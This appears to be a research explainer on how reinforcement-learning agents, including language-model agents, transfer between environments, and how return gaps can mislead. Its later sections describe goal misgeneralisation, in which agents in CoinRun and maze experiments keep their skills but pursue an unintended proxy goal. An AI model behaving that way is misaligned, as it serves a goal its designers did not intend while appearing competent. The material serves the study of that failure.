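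Studies of language-model agents usually report the transfer gain over the starting model's score. Neither the source–target gap nor the transfer shortfall takes that score into account. The gain is more likely to be negative for a language model than for a robot that starts with random weights, because the language model already has abilities that it can lose in training.

### Five text environments

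In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues trained agents in five text-only environments. In WebShop, the agent finds a product that fits a request, and in SearchQA it answers questions. In TextCraft it crafts items from the game Minecraft, in ALFWorld it does household chores such as heating or cleaning an object, and in BabyAI it finds and moves objects on a grid.

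Xi and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time, then tested each resulting agent in all five environments. They used GRPO, which samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The scores below are the 7-billion-parameter model's averages over eight attempts at each test task. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, while the other three environments give full credit or none.

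| Trained in | WebShop | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.59 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 88.79 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 80.33 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 77.95 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 |

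Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the training environment but only 3.44 in the others. For the smaller model, the averages were 51 and 3.32. Training helped much more with new tasks in the same environment. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

The average change of 3.44 points combines changes ranging from −18 to +18. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) warns that positive and negative gaps can cancel out when averaged over environments, and it averages their absolute values instead. For the 20 transfers in this table, the average absolute change is 6.8 points, about twice the signed average.

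Much of the variation in transfer depends on the target environment. Agents trained in other environments gained 10.6 points on average in BabyAI and 4.2 in TextCraft, gained nothing in SearchQA, and lost 1.4 in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft require little background knowledge, whereas SearchQA and ALFWorld accept only exact actions and give sparse feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action. But they classify TextCraft as equally strict, with equally sparse rewards, so these two features can't be the full explanation.

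They report no repeated training runs, and BabyAI has only 90 test tasks, so a difference of a point or two in this table means little.

### WebShop and BabyAI in both directions

The largest loss in the table is in transfer from BabyAI to WebShop, while transfer from WebShop to BabyAI gives one of the larger gains.

| Measure | WebShop to BabyAI | BabyAI to WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Source–target gap | 86.50 − 79.21 = 7.29 | 88.79 − 10.25 = 78.54 |
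| Transfer shortfall | 88.79 − 79.21 = 9.58 | 86.50 − 10.25 = 76.25 |
| Transfer gain | 79.21 − 67.00 = +12.21 | 10.25 − 28.59 = −18.34 |

All three measures favour the direction from WebShop to BabyAI, but for different reasons. The gaps differ because the two agents together score 71 points more in BabyAI than in WebShop. The shortfalls differ because the WebShop agent scores 67 points more than the BabyAI agent over both environments. The gains differ because training raised the WebShop agent's score in BabyAI but lowered the BabyAI agent's score in WebShop by almost two thirds. Most of the WebShop agent's high score in BabyAI did not come from training, since it scored 67 before training and 79 after.

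Xi and colleagues attribute the loss to the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. They believe the agent came to depend on the list and lost some of its ability to plan over many steps. In an environment without a list, it could no longer produce valid actions reliably.

The agent plausibly depends on the list of valid actions, but that doesn't fit all of the results. The same 7-billion-parameter agent improved by 5.6 points in TextCraft and 1.6 in ALFWorld, neither of which listed valid actions in this study. The smaller model gained 13.06 points in WebShop after training in BabyAI, more than the 9.08 it gained in BabyAI after training in WebShop. Both WebShop changes are too large to be explained by the random choice of 200 test tasks, although each may be specific to one training run. Training a new agent in BabyAI without the list would test the explanation.

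Training in BabyAI lowered WebShop scores for some agents but not others. An agent trained first in WebShop still scored 86 in WebShop after BabyAI training, while an agent trained first in TextCraft fell from 38 to 23. The drop was therefore largest for agents that had never practised shopping or searching.

The result also depends on model size for pairs other than BabyAI and WebShop. In 6 of the 20 transfers, one model gained and the other lost. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise, but training in WebShop raised the smaller model's ALFWorld score by 9.9 points and lowered the larger model's by 2.4.

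### How the transferred agents fail

Xi and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the agents' failures into eight types. One type, which they call confirmation bias, made up more than 10% of failures in every environment. In these failures, the agent concludes that it has found the answer or finished a step, and stops checking.

Some types of failure depended more than others on where the agent had trained. In WebShop, contradicting or forgetting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures by agents trained there and 21.9% by agents trained elsewhere. In SearchQA, guessing instead of searching accounted for similar shares, 23.8% for agents trained there and 21.2% for those trained elsewhere. These are shares of failures, not of all attempts, and agents trained in WebShop fail there much less often. The comparison leaves out the starting model, so it doesn't show whether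 training elsewhere caused the contradictions and forgetting or just failed to correct them.

Training in SearchQA added 18 points in WebShop for the larger model, and individual episodes suggest why. The starting model tended to paste the whole request into the shop's search bar, which brought up irrelevant products. The agent trained in SearchQA had learned to search for the key details and pick out what mattered from a long page of results. By contrast, an agent trained in ALFWorld and tested in SearchQA kept repeating almost the same search and getting the same results.

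### A study in which most scores fell

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* and found mostly losses. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (where the agent carries out experiments in a simulated laboratory) and Sokoban (a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck). They ran each experiment with three training seeds and averaged the success rate over the last four checkpoints.

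Their model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so its success rate there could hardly fall. They therefore prepared two starting models. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second was trained to imitate expert play in ScienceWorld and some of the first model's attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates in per cent.

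| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First starting model** | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| ALFWorld | 73.0 | 15.2 | 14.0 | – |
| WebShop | 10.8 | 58.0 | 12.8 | – |
| Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | 48.5 | – |
| **Second starting model** | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
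| ScienceWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

In 16 of the 18 transfers, the agent did worse in the new environment than it had before training. The average drop was 9.5 points for agents trained from the first starting model and 4.4 points for those trained from the second.

The starting model often mattered more than the training environment. After training in Sokoban, the first model scored 19.4 points lower in WebShop, while the second scored only 4.3 points lower. Liu and colleagues conclude that the imitation stage protects the abilities it covers and leaves others more vulnerable. Sokoban was not part of that stage, and the second model's score there fell in every transfer, while the first model's rose slightly.

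Other agents were trained and tested without reasoning step by step before acting. Agents trained in ALFWorld from the first starting model succeeded there about as often without reasoning (77%) as with it (73%). But in WebShop, agents trained in ALFWorld from the second starting model succeeded only 1% of the time without reasoning, compared with 30.5% with it. Reasoning seems to matter much more in an unfamiliar environment. Because reasoning was removed from both training and testing, the comparison doesn't show whether training without it lowered success or the test was too hard without it.

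### What makes a good training environment?

To find which training environments do the least harm to an agent's other abilities, Liu and colleagues ranked the environments separately on each target and added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. Ranking within each target is sensible because average losses depend heavily on which targets an agent faces. For the first starting model, training on Sokoban caused the largest average loss of the three training environments, but only because one of Sokoban's two targets was WebShop, where the model had just trained and its performance could fall the most.

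They then looked for properties that matched the ranking and settled on two. "State information richness" is how much information the agent has to read at each step, measured by the average number of characters. "Planning complexity" is how hard it is to put together a long plan, measured by the average number of steps the second starting model took, with every failure counted as the maximum of 50.

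| Training environment | Sum of ranks | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Starting success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 3 | 2,851 | 43.5 | 18.0% |
| Sokoban | 5 | 3,114 | 44.0 | 14.1% |
| WebShop | 6 | 3,063 | 33.9 | 38.3% |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 1,572 | 42.0 | 21.9% |

The two best environments score fairly high on both properties, while ALFWorld scores low on the first and WebShop on the second. This is weak evidence because there are only four environments, and an analyst who can choose among many properties after seeing the ranking will probably find a pair that fits. Liu and colleagues call the evidence indicative.

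The measures are also questionable. Planning complexity counts each failure as 50 steps, so it mostly reflects how often the starting model fails, and it ranks the environments in the same order as the failure rate does. Three of the four planning complexity values also lie within two steps of each other. The character count depends on formatting as well as the task. Liu and colleagues rewrote Sokoban's grid as a list of coordinates because the model couldn't learn from the original layout.

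The evidence against using similarity between environments as a guide is more convincing. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve finding and handling objects in rooms, yet agents trained in Sokoban succeeded more often in ScienceWorld (13%) than agents trained in ALFWorld (10%). Sokoban kept its advantage in the overall ranking even after longer training, when agents had improved more in Sokoban than the ALFWorld agents had in ALFWorld.

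The strongest test of richness changes the text an agent reads but not its task. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to the training text, such as descriptions of dirty mugs in ALFWorld, advertisements in WebShop and unreachable objects outside the walls in Sokoban. The agents then did better in 11 of 15 transfers and worse in 3. For the first starting model, the paper reports that total success in the other environments rose by 33% after training in ALFWorld, 36% after WebShop and 43% after Sokoban, but the success rates in the same table give increases of only 20%, 22% and 30%. For the second starting model, total success rose by 7%, 33% and 6%.

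Even with the added text, 14 of the 15 scores stayed below the starting model's. The extra sentences reduced the drop in scores but produced little positive transfer. They may have helped by teaching agents to ignore distractions, so an environment whose text is long because every detail matters might not have the same effect.

### The same pair with opposite results

Both studies trained agents in ALFWorld and tested them in WebShop. Both used the GRPO algorithm with eight attempts at each task, but their results have opposite signs.

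| Starting model | WebShop before | WebShop after ALFWorld training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 15.3 | 21.9 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 28.6 | 34.3 | +5.7 |
| Llama, brief WebShop training | 34.4 | 15.2 | −19.2 |
| Llama, imitation stage | 38.3 | 30.5 | −7.8 |

One table in the paper by Liu and colleagues gives the two Llama results as 10.8 and 17.8 instead of 15.2 and 30.5. The higher figures are probably right, because they appear in several other tables and Liu and colleagues rank the 15.2 as tied with Sokoban's 15.0.

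Prior training is an obvious reason for the difference. The first Llama model could hardly shop until it had 20 steps of practice, so most of the 19 points it lost came from skill it had only just learned. Its final score of 15.2 is still well above that of the original Llama. The Qwen models had no special training in WebShop, so whatever shopping ability they had came from general skills that ALFWorld training may have left intact.

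The prompts also differed. All four environments in Liu and colleagues' experiments listed the available actions, while Xi and colleagues report such a list only for BabyAI. Liu and colleagues' agents always had a list and still did worse after transfer in nearly every case, so losing the list is probably not the main cause of negative transfer.

The two studies also scored WebShop differently. Xi and colleagues gave partial credit for a product that met some of the requirements, while Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. An agent that found more products that were nearly right and fewer that were perfect would improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. The studies also allowed different numbers of steps, 20 and 15. Without experiments that change one of these factors at a time, we cannot tell which of them reversed the result.

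Environments with the same name can differ in such ways. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ALFWorld from AgentGym, the same collection that Xi and colleagues drew on, but lists the exact available actions at every turn. Zhang and colleagues define an environment by its rules of interaction, including the available actions and what the agent observes. By that definition, ALFWorld with this list may be a different environment from ALFWorld without it.

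Other studies also find that the outcome depends on more than the two environments. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models on the same mathematics problems, and the two families' scores moved in opposite directions on many other kinds of task. *State2State* (2026) found that extra training in ScienceWorld improved results in ALFWorld, whereas Liu and colleagues found a small loss for the same pair. The *State2State* agents trained on goals taken from states a program reached while exploring, instead of tasks written by people.

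A statement such as "ALFWorld transfers to WebShop" is incomplete unless it specifies the starting model, its earlier training, the prompt and the scoring rule. A published transfer matrix describes one such set-up, so an engineer choosing a training environment can use it to decide what to try, but she should measure the gain on her own model before relying on it.

### Puzzles and games in pictures

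In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built a platform of 179 visual environments and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text. Their first matrix covers six categories of puzzle that need a single answer. For each category, they trained a model on all but two of the puzzles, then tested it on the two held-out puzzles from every category. Even the native scores, for the category a model was trained on, therefore come from unfamiliar puzzles.

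To summarise how widely a source helps, they define its transfer breadth as the sum of its gains over all targets, with losses counted as zero:

B(s) = Σ_t max(0, Δ_{s→t}),

where Δ_{s→t} is the change in score on target t after training on source s. The first row below gives starting scores and the others give changes in points. The last column leaves out the source's gain in its own category.

| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles | Breadth | Breadth elsewhere |
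|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 | | |
| Algorithmic | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 | 28.7 | 27.8 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 | 33.1 | 16.4 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 | 27.2 | 18.2 |
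| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 | 28.6 | 21.7 |

Meng and colleagues report that Cognition, which includes tasks such as rotating shapes and completing patterns, has the greatest breadth. They suggest that its variety teaches reusable skills, while Geometry is narrow and encourages shortcuts. But half of Cognition's breadth comes from its gain in its own category, which isn't transfer, and without that gain it drops from first to fifth.

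The corrected figure is also biased, because it excludes gains on Cognition only for the model trained there, and Cognition is the target where models trained on other sources gain most. On the four targets new to both, the Cognition model gains 14.2 points and the Algorithmic model 12.3. Breadth therefore doesn't reliably rank the sources, though Geometry does poorly on either version of the figure, even before its losses are counted.

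Transfer also depends on the target category. About three quarters of the gains outside the training category are in Cognition and Logic, where the starting model already scored above 30. It scored below 8 in the other categories, and few models improved much there. In three of the six categories, a model trained on a different category beat the one trained on that category, which suggests that training on those three taught little that carried over to their held-out puzzles.

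Meng and colleagues also infer from the matrix a hierarchy of skills, in which some are prerequisites for others, because training on Logic raised Cognition by 11.0 points while training on Cognition raised Logic by only 5.8. However, this asymmetry seems to come from how much the model could gain in each category, since native training added 16.7 points in Cognition and 9.0 in Logic. As a share of the native gain, the two transfers are almost equal, at 66% and 64%. Measured by the shortfall from native training, transfer from Cognition to Logic was better (3.1 points short) than transfer from Logic to Cognition (5.7 points short).

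The second matrix covers four games that take many turns. In FrozenLake the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes, and in 2048 it slides numbered tiles together. The scores are returns multiplied by 100.

| Trained on | FrozenLake | 2048 | Minesweeper | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| FrozenLake | 97.7 | −2.5 | 7.6 | 14.1 |
| 2048 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
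| Minesweeper | 45.3 | 1.2 | 42.4 | 15.1 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 31.8 |

Here the starting model could hardly play, so the transfer gain is nearly the same as the score. Eleven of the twelve transfers are positive, including gains of 25 to 45 points in FrozenLake. The exception is the transfer from FrozenLake to 2048, where Meng and colleagues suspect that cautious, local habits hurt in a game that rearranges the whole board. They describe transfer between these games as more fragile than between the puzzles, but losses are no more common here (1 of 12 transfers, against 5 of 30 between the puzzles).

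Whether transfer looks better from FrozenLake to Minesweeper or the reverse depends on the measure. The source–target gap is 90.1 from FrozenLake to Minesweeper and −2.9 in the other direction, which makes the second direction look far better. The shortfalls are 34.8 and 52.4, which make the first look better. The results differ because a trained agent can score almost 100 on FrozenLake, far more than on Minesweeper. Neither matrix includes the variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may not be real.

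### Newer and larger models

Later experiments suggest that transfer is strongest between environments that require the same kind of work. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately in six bargaining and scheduling environments, then tested each agent in all six. Training in one game improved performance in games with a similar structure, and training in one environment that involved bargaining over several issues helped in nearly all the others. Training in environments with an unusual structure did not help elsewhere. Hua and colleagues describe the transfer as strongly directional. They used the results to plan how to combine the six specialists into one agent, whose average score slightly exceeded GPT-5.1's.

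The training method can matter as much as the tasks. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning on 400 examples of tool use raised average scores on unfamiliar tool-use tests by about one point. A method that adapts the learning environment as the agent improves raised them by 2.2 to 4.3 times as much. Both results come from a single run per condition.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) found broader transfer, but for a different skill. It trained a model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands, rather than to choose the commands. After 100 training steps, the model's score had risen by 14.2 points on terminal tasks, 11.5 on software engineering, 11.8 on search and 5.0 on calls to external tools. These scores measure the accuracy of predictions, not return, though knowing what an action will do should help an agent choose well.

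Most of these models are small by the standards of late 2026. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) of Surge AI trained a much larger one, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code. They trained it on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts at the company and tested it on six outside benchmarks. None of the benchmark tasks appeared in training, and four of the benchmarks came out after the company had collected its data.

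The model improved on all six tests, by 4.7 to 20 points. Its success rate rose from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, where it fixes faults in existing software, and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench used a different harness (the program that supplies the model's tools and instructions and carries out its actions) from the one used in training. The improvement there shows that a gain can persist when the interface changes, which is encouraging after the trouble with lists of valid actions.

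The largest gain, on SWE-Marathon, is also the least certain. The tasks involve building complete software systems, which takes hours, and the model went from 1 success in 20 to 5. Even if those 5 include the original success, the four new ones could be due to chance (p = 0.125). Combined over the five independent sets of tasks, however, the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). That calculation only accounts for chance in testing one trained model, and a second training run might give larger or smaller gains.

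All six benchmarks involve programming, so the experiment tests transfer between similar environments, more like two shops than a household and a shop. Mehta and colleagues also cite their group's earlier work on transfer between less similar tasks. A model trained on office tasks that included no software engineering improved from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro.

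## What can a gap reveal about what the agent has learned?

A small return gap is not enough to show that an agent has learned a general skill, nor is a large one enough to show that it has memorised its training environment.

### Small gaps without a general skill

A gap can be small because the agent is weak and has little return to lose, as with a random policy, or because a strong agent was tested in a target too similar to the source. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiment, the best agents did almost as well on new levels as on their training levels. This is good evidence that they could cope with unfamiliar obstacles, but not that they had learned to seek the coin. The coin was at the far right of every training and new level, so an agent that just ran right and dodged obstacles would have earned the same scores.

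A language model's pretraining data may also have included solutions to the target tasks, in which case the model can score well on them whatever it learned in the source. Testing the starting model helps to reveal this. For example, most of the high BabyAI score of Xi and colleagues' WebShop agent came from abilities the starting model already had. This check could miss memorised solutions that the starting model rarely produces, if training makes it produce them more often. A safer test uses tasks newer than the pretraining data.

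### Large gaps without memorisation

A large gap may only mean that the target is harder. Blüml and colleagues tried to rule this out by making games easier. HackAtari, their collection of modified Atari games, changes values in a game's memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one modification stops all the cars. To check that people could handle such changes, they recruited 128 volunteers. Each volunteer practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a modified version for 15 minutes each. People kept up their scores on many of the modified games, while every type of agent scored lower on them overall.

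An easier game can still offer fewer points. In Kangaroo, one modification removes the dangerous monkeys, which the player can otherwise punch for points, so even a perfect player might score less. The human scores also help here because they show what a capable player can still earn.

An agent can also fail because it has to act in an unfamiliar format. BabyAI's listed actions may be an example, and programming is a clearer one. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on programming problems in Python, then asked it to solve the same problems in C++. An average of 17.6% of its C++ programs failed to compile when it had learned by imitating written solutions, compared with 5.5% when it had learned by reinforcement learning. A program that doesn't compile scores zero even if its method is correct.

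Sometimes training doesn't provide enough information to determine what the target environment requires. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to find lines rather than yellow objects, and nothing in training distinguished the two goals.

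Showing that an agent has memorised levels requires evidence besides the gap. In their work on DRED, Garcin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to use an agent's internal representation of the screen to identify which of 200 Procgen levels the agent was playing. The classifier was right 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Across games and training methods, the amount of information about the level in the representation had a correlation of 0.6 with the gap. Memorisation therefore seems to be a common cause of gaps in Procgen, although a network can contain information about a level without acting on it.

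### The moved coin

The best-known example of a misleading gap comes from a modified version of CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, where the coin was worth 10 points and always stood next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

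This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. The reward was correct throughout, but in training the agent earned the same reward for running to the right-hand end as for collecting the coin, and running right seems to have been easier to learn.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. For comparison, the paper also tested a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The program collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin is often on the way.

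These figures show why we can't tell from a low return whether an agent has lost ability or is competently pursuing another goal. The trained agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava, while the program ignored them, yet the two earned almost the same return. An agent that dies before reaching the coin scores zero, and so does one that skilfully jumps over it. Someone who saw only the 59% might think that the agent had kept more than half of its ability to find coins.

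### Lost ability or another goal?

To tell these explanations apart, Langosco and colleagues looked at how episodes ended. They counted an episode as a failure of ability if the agent died or got stuck, and as pursuit of the wrong goal if it reached the end without the coin.

They also tested whether the agent's goal was to move right or to reach the wall that had always been next to the coin. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent went through and kept moving right. But the critic, the part of a PPO agent that predicts future reward, predicted the most reward just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

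A more formal test compares two explanations of an agent's path, either that the agent is heading for a particular square or that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to the cell in front of it. Langosco and colleagues applied the test to paths they constructed in a small grid. For paths to the goal's old position, the first explanation was about e^(30 − 14.1), or 8 million, times as likely as the second. For paths that wandered at random unless they happened to meet a memorised route, the first explanation had a probability of only 7%. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the test is more useful as a definition than as a tool. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires, in its own definition, that the agent be capable in the new environment but with respect to the wrong goal.

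### How much variety is enough?

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to learn to collect them anywhere.

A smaller share may not be enough, because ignoring the coin would hardly lower the training return. Suppose a perfect policy earns 1 in every level, and the coin is away from the right-hand end in a share α of training levels. A policy that always runs to the end loses at most α on average. With α = 0.001, its training return is at least 0.999, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible return may produce this policy. In a target environment where the coin is never at the right-hand end, the same policy could earn a return close to 0.

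*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a general version of this argument and tests it in three simple maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner instead of the cheese, unless at least about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of training levels was enough to prevent the equivalent failure. The failing agents scored well on the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner, which confirmed that they were still competent.

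They then tried methods that favour training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese falls far short whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods select more of those levels. In the corner game, all of them worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere. But the methods need a good estimate of the best possible return. In a harder game with keys and chests, one method with poor estimates did worse than ordinary training.

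More recently, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent will pursue in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to compute a single score for every object. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had rewarded consistency between unfamiliar objects.

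Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The feature an agent follows may therefore depend on the particular shapes and colours, and on training details. Each of the 108 agents also came from a single training seed.

### The over-generalisation gap

An agent can also learn the wrong task because its training levels no longer match the intended ones. Garcin, Guo and colleagues studied this in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), using a grid world where the agent sees only the squares next to it. In the 512 original levels, moss tends to grow near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent follows the moss. Some training methods generate extra levels without preserving this pattern, and an agent that practises on them has less reason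 to follow moss.

Agents trained by these methods scored poorly on new levels of the original kind, yet their ordinary generalisation gap was small because they also did poorly on the 512 original levels. They tended to do well on the levels their own training had generated, so they weren't simply incapable. Garcin and colleagues propose a second measure to detect this:

OverGap(π) = Σ_x P_Λ(x) J_x(π) − J_orig(π).

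Λ is the set of levels the agent trains on, including the generated ones, and P_Λ(x) is the probability that training selects level x. J_orig(π) is the average return on the original levels. Suppose an agent earns an average return of 0.80 on the levels it trains on, 0.30 on the original levels and 0.28 on new levels of the original kind. The ordinary gap, between the original and new levels, is only 0.02, but the over-generalisation gap, between the training and original levels, is 0.50.

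The generated levels may be easier, but that can't fully explain the gap, since agents trained with Garcin and colleagues' own method did much better on new levels of the original kind.

### When the best training policy is the wrong one

The failures described so far came from agents that learned the wrong thing. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that even a policy that is optimal in every training level can be a poor choice for new ones. A limited set of levels leaves the agent uncertain about how new levels work, and ordinary training does not teach it to act sensibly under that uncertainty.

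One example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With practice, the robot learns to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, but it might read only 80% of new maps correctly.

| Policy | Training zoos | New zoos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the map | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
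| Look through the windows | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Training favours using the map, although looking through the windows works better in new zoos. The map shows where the otters are, so no information is missing from the environment, but the robot isn't certain that it has read the map correctly.

Ghosh and colleagues formalise this by imagining all the environments M that are consistent with the training data D. At the start of each test episode, chance selects one of them without telling the agent which. If the agent's prior beliefs are sound, its expected test return is

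J_test(π) = 𝔼[J_M(π) | D],

the average over these possible environments. They call this an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable decision process in which the hidden fact is something the agent doesn't know about its environment.

They demonstrated the problem with a task in which the agent guesses what item of clothing a picture shows. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess, and the episode ends when it guesses correctly. A standard agent learned to name the training pictures correctly, but when it was wrong about a new picture, it repeated the same guess.

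Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a new picture shows a shirt, 20% sure that it shows a coat and 10% sure that it shows a dress, and that these probabilities are accurate. The episode allows 20 guesses. If the agent always guesses "shirt", its expected return is 0.3 × (−20) = −6. If it rules out each wrong answer and tries the next most likely one, its expected return is −(0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = −0.4. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by choosing at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an expected return of about −1.6.

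On training pictures, where the agent is certain, all three strategies earn 0, so their gaps are 6, 0.4 and 1.6, even though all three use the same knowledge of clothes. The size of the gap therefore depends on how the agent acts when it is unsure, as well as on what it has learned. This may be one reason why sampling actions helped Keshari's agents so much on new levels of Miner.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the idea in Procgen. With only 50 training levels of the game Maze, a PPO agent's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy. They then trained four policies on overlapping sets of levels, encouraged them to agree, and combined them to keep any action that at least one policy favoured. The combined policy avoided the decline. With 200 levels, it beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. Four policies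 represent uncertainty only roughly. Generic randomness is not a reliable substitute, because the right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is.

### Tests that separate the explanations

An agent trained in the target environment shows how much return is available there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed such a reference because some of their test mazes had no solution, so a perfect score was impossible. Agents trained entirely on levels like those in the test showed what a good score would be.

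Changing one factor at a time shows which feature of the environment affects the agent's return. In HackAtari, Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels and changed nothing else. But a single change can have several effects. An agent that runs past a moved CoinRun coin reaches the end of the level with no coin there, which never happened in training.

If the agent seems competent, a behavioural probe can show what it is pursuing. The probe puts the agent in a situation where two possible goals lead to different actions, such as a permeable wall or a maze with two objects. The experimenter should choose the goals before looking at the results, because it is easy to find a goal afterwards that fits almost any path.

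Brief retraining in the target can show whether the agent still has useful skills. If it recovers much faster than a new agent learns, it probably kept those skills and lacked only the right goal. In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, their method proposed two possible rewards for the moved-coin levels, and a person could pick the correct one. After 100,000 further steps of training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. The standard agent had needed 200 million steps of training, so the retrained agent probably did not relearn how to run and jump in that time. However, the experiment did not compare it with an agent trained from scratch for 100,000 steps, and the method is a proprietary product of the company that ran the experiment.

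An agent can keep its old goal even if it scores highly after retraining. Brown and Young trained most of their agents to reach one object, then trained them for another 3 million steps to reach a different one. In new mazes, these agents still favoured features of the first object, even when the second object did not share them. An agent retrained until it succeeds in the target environment may therefore return to its old behaviour in a third.

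### Comparing agents with the same source score

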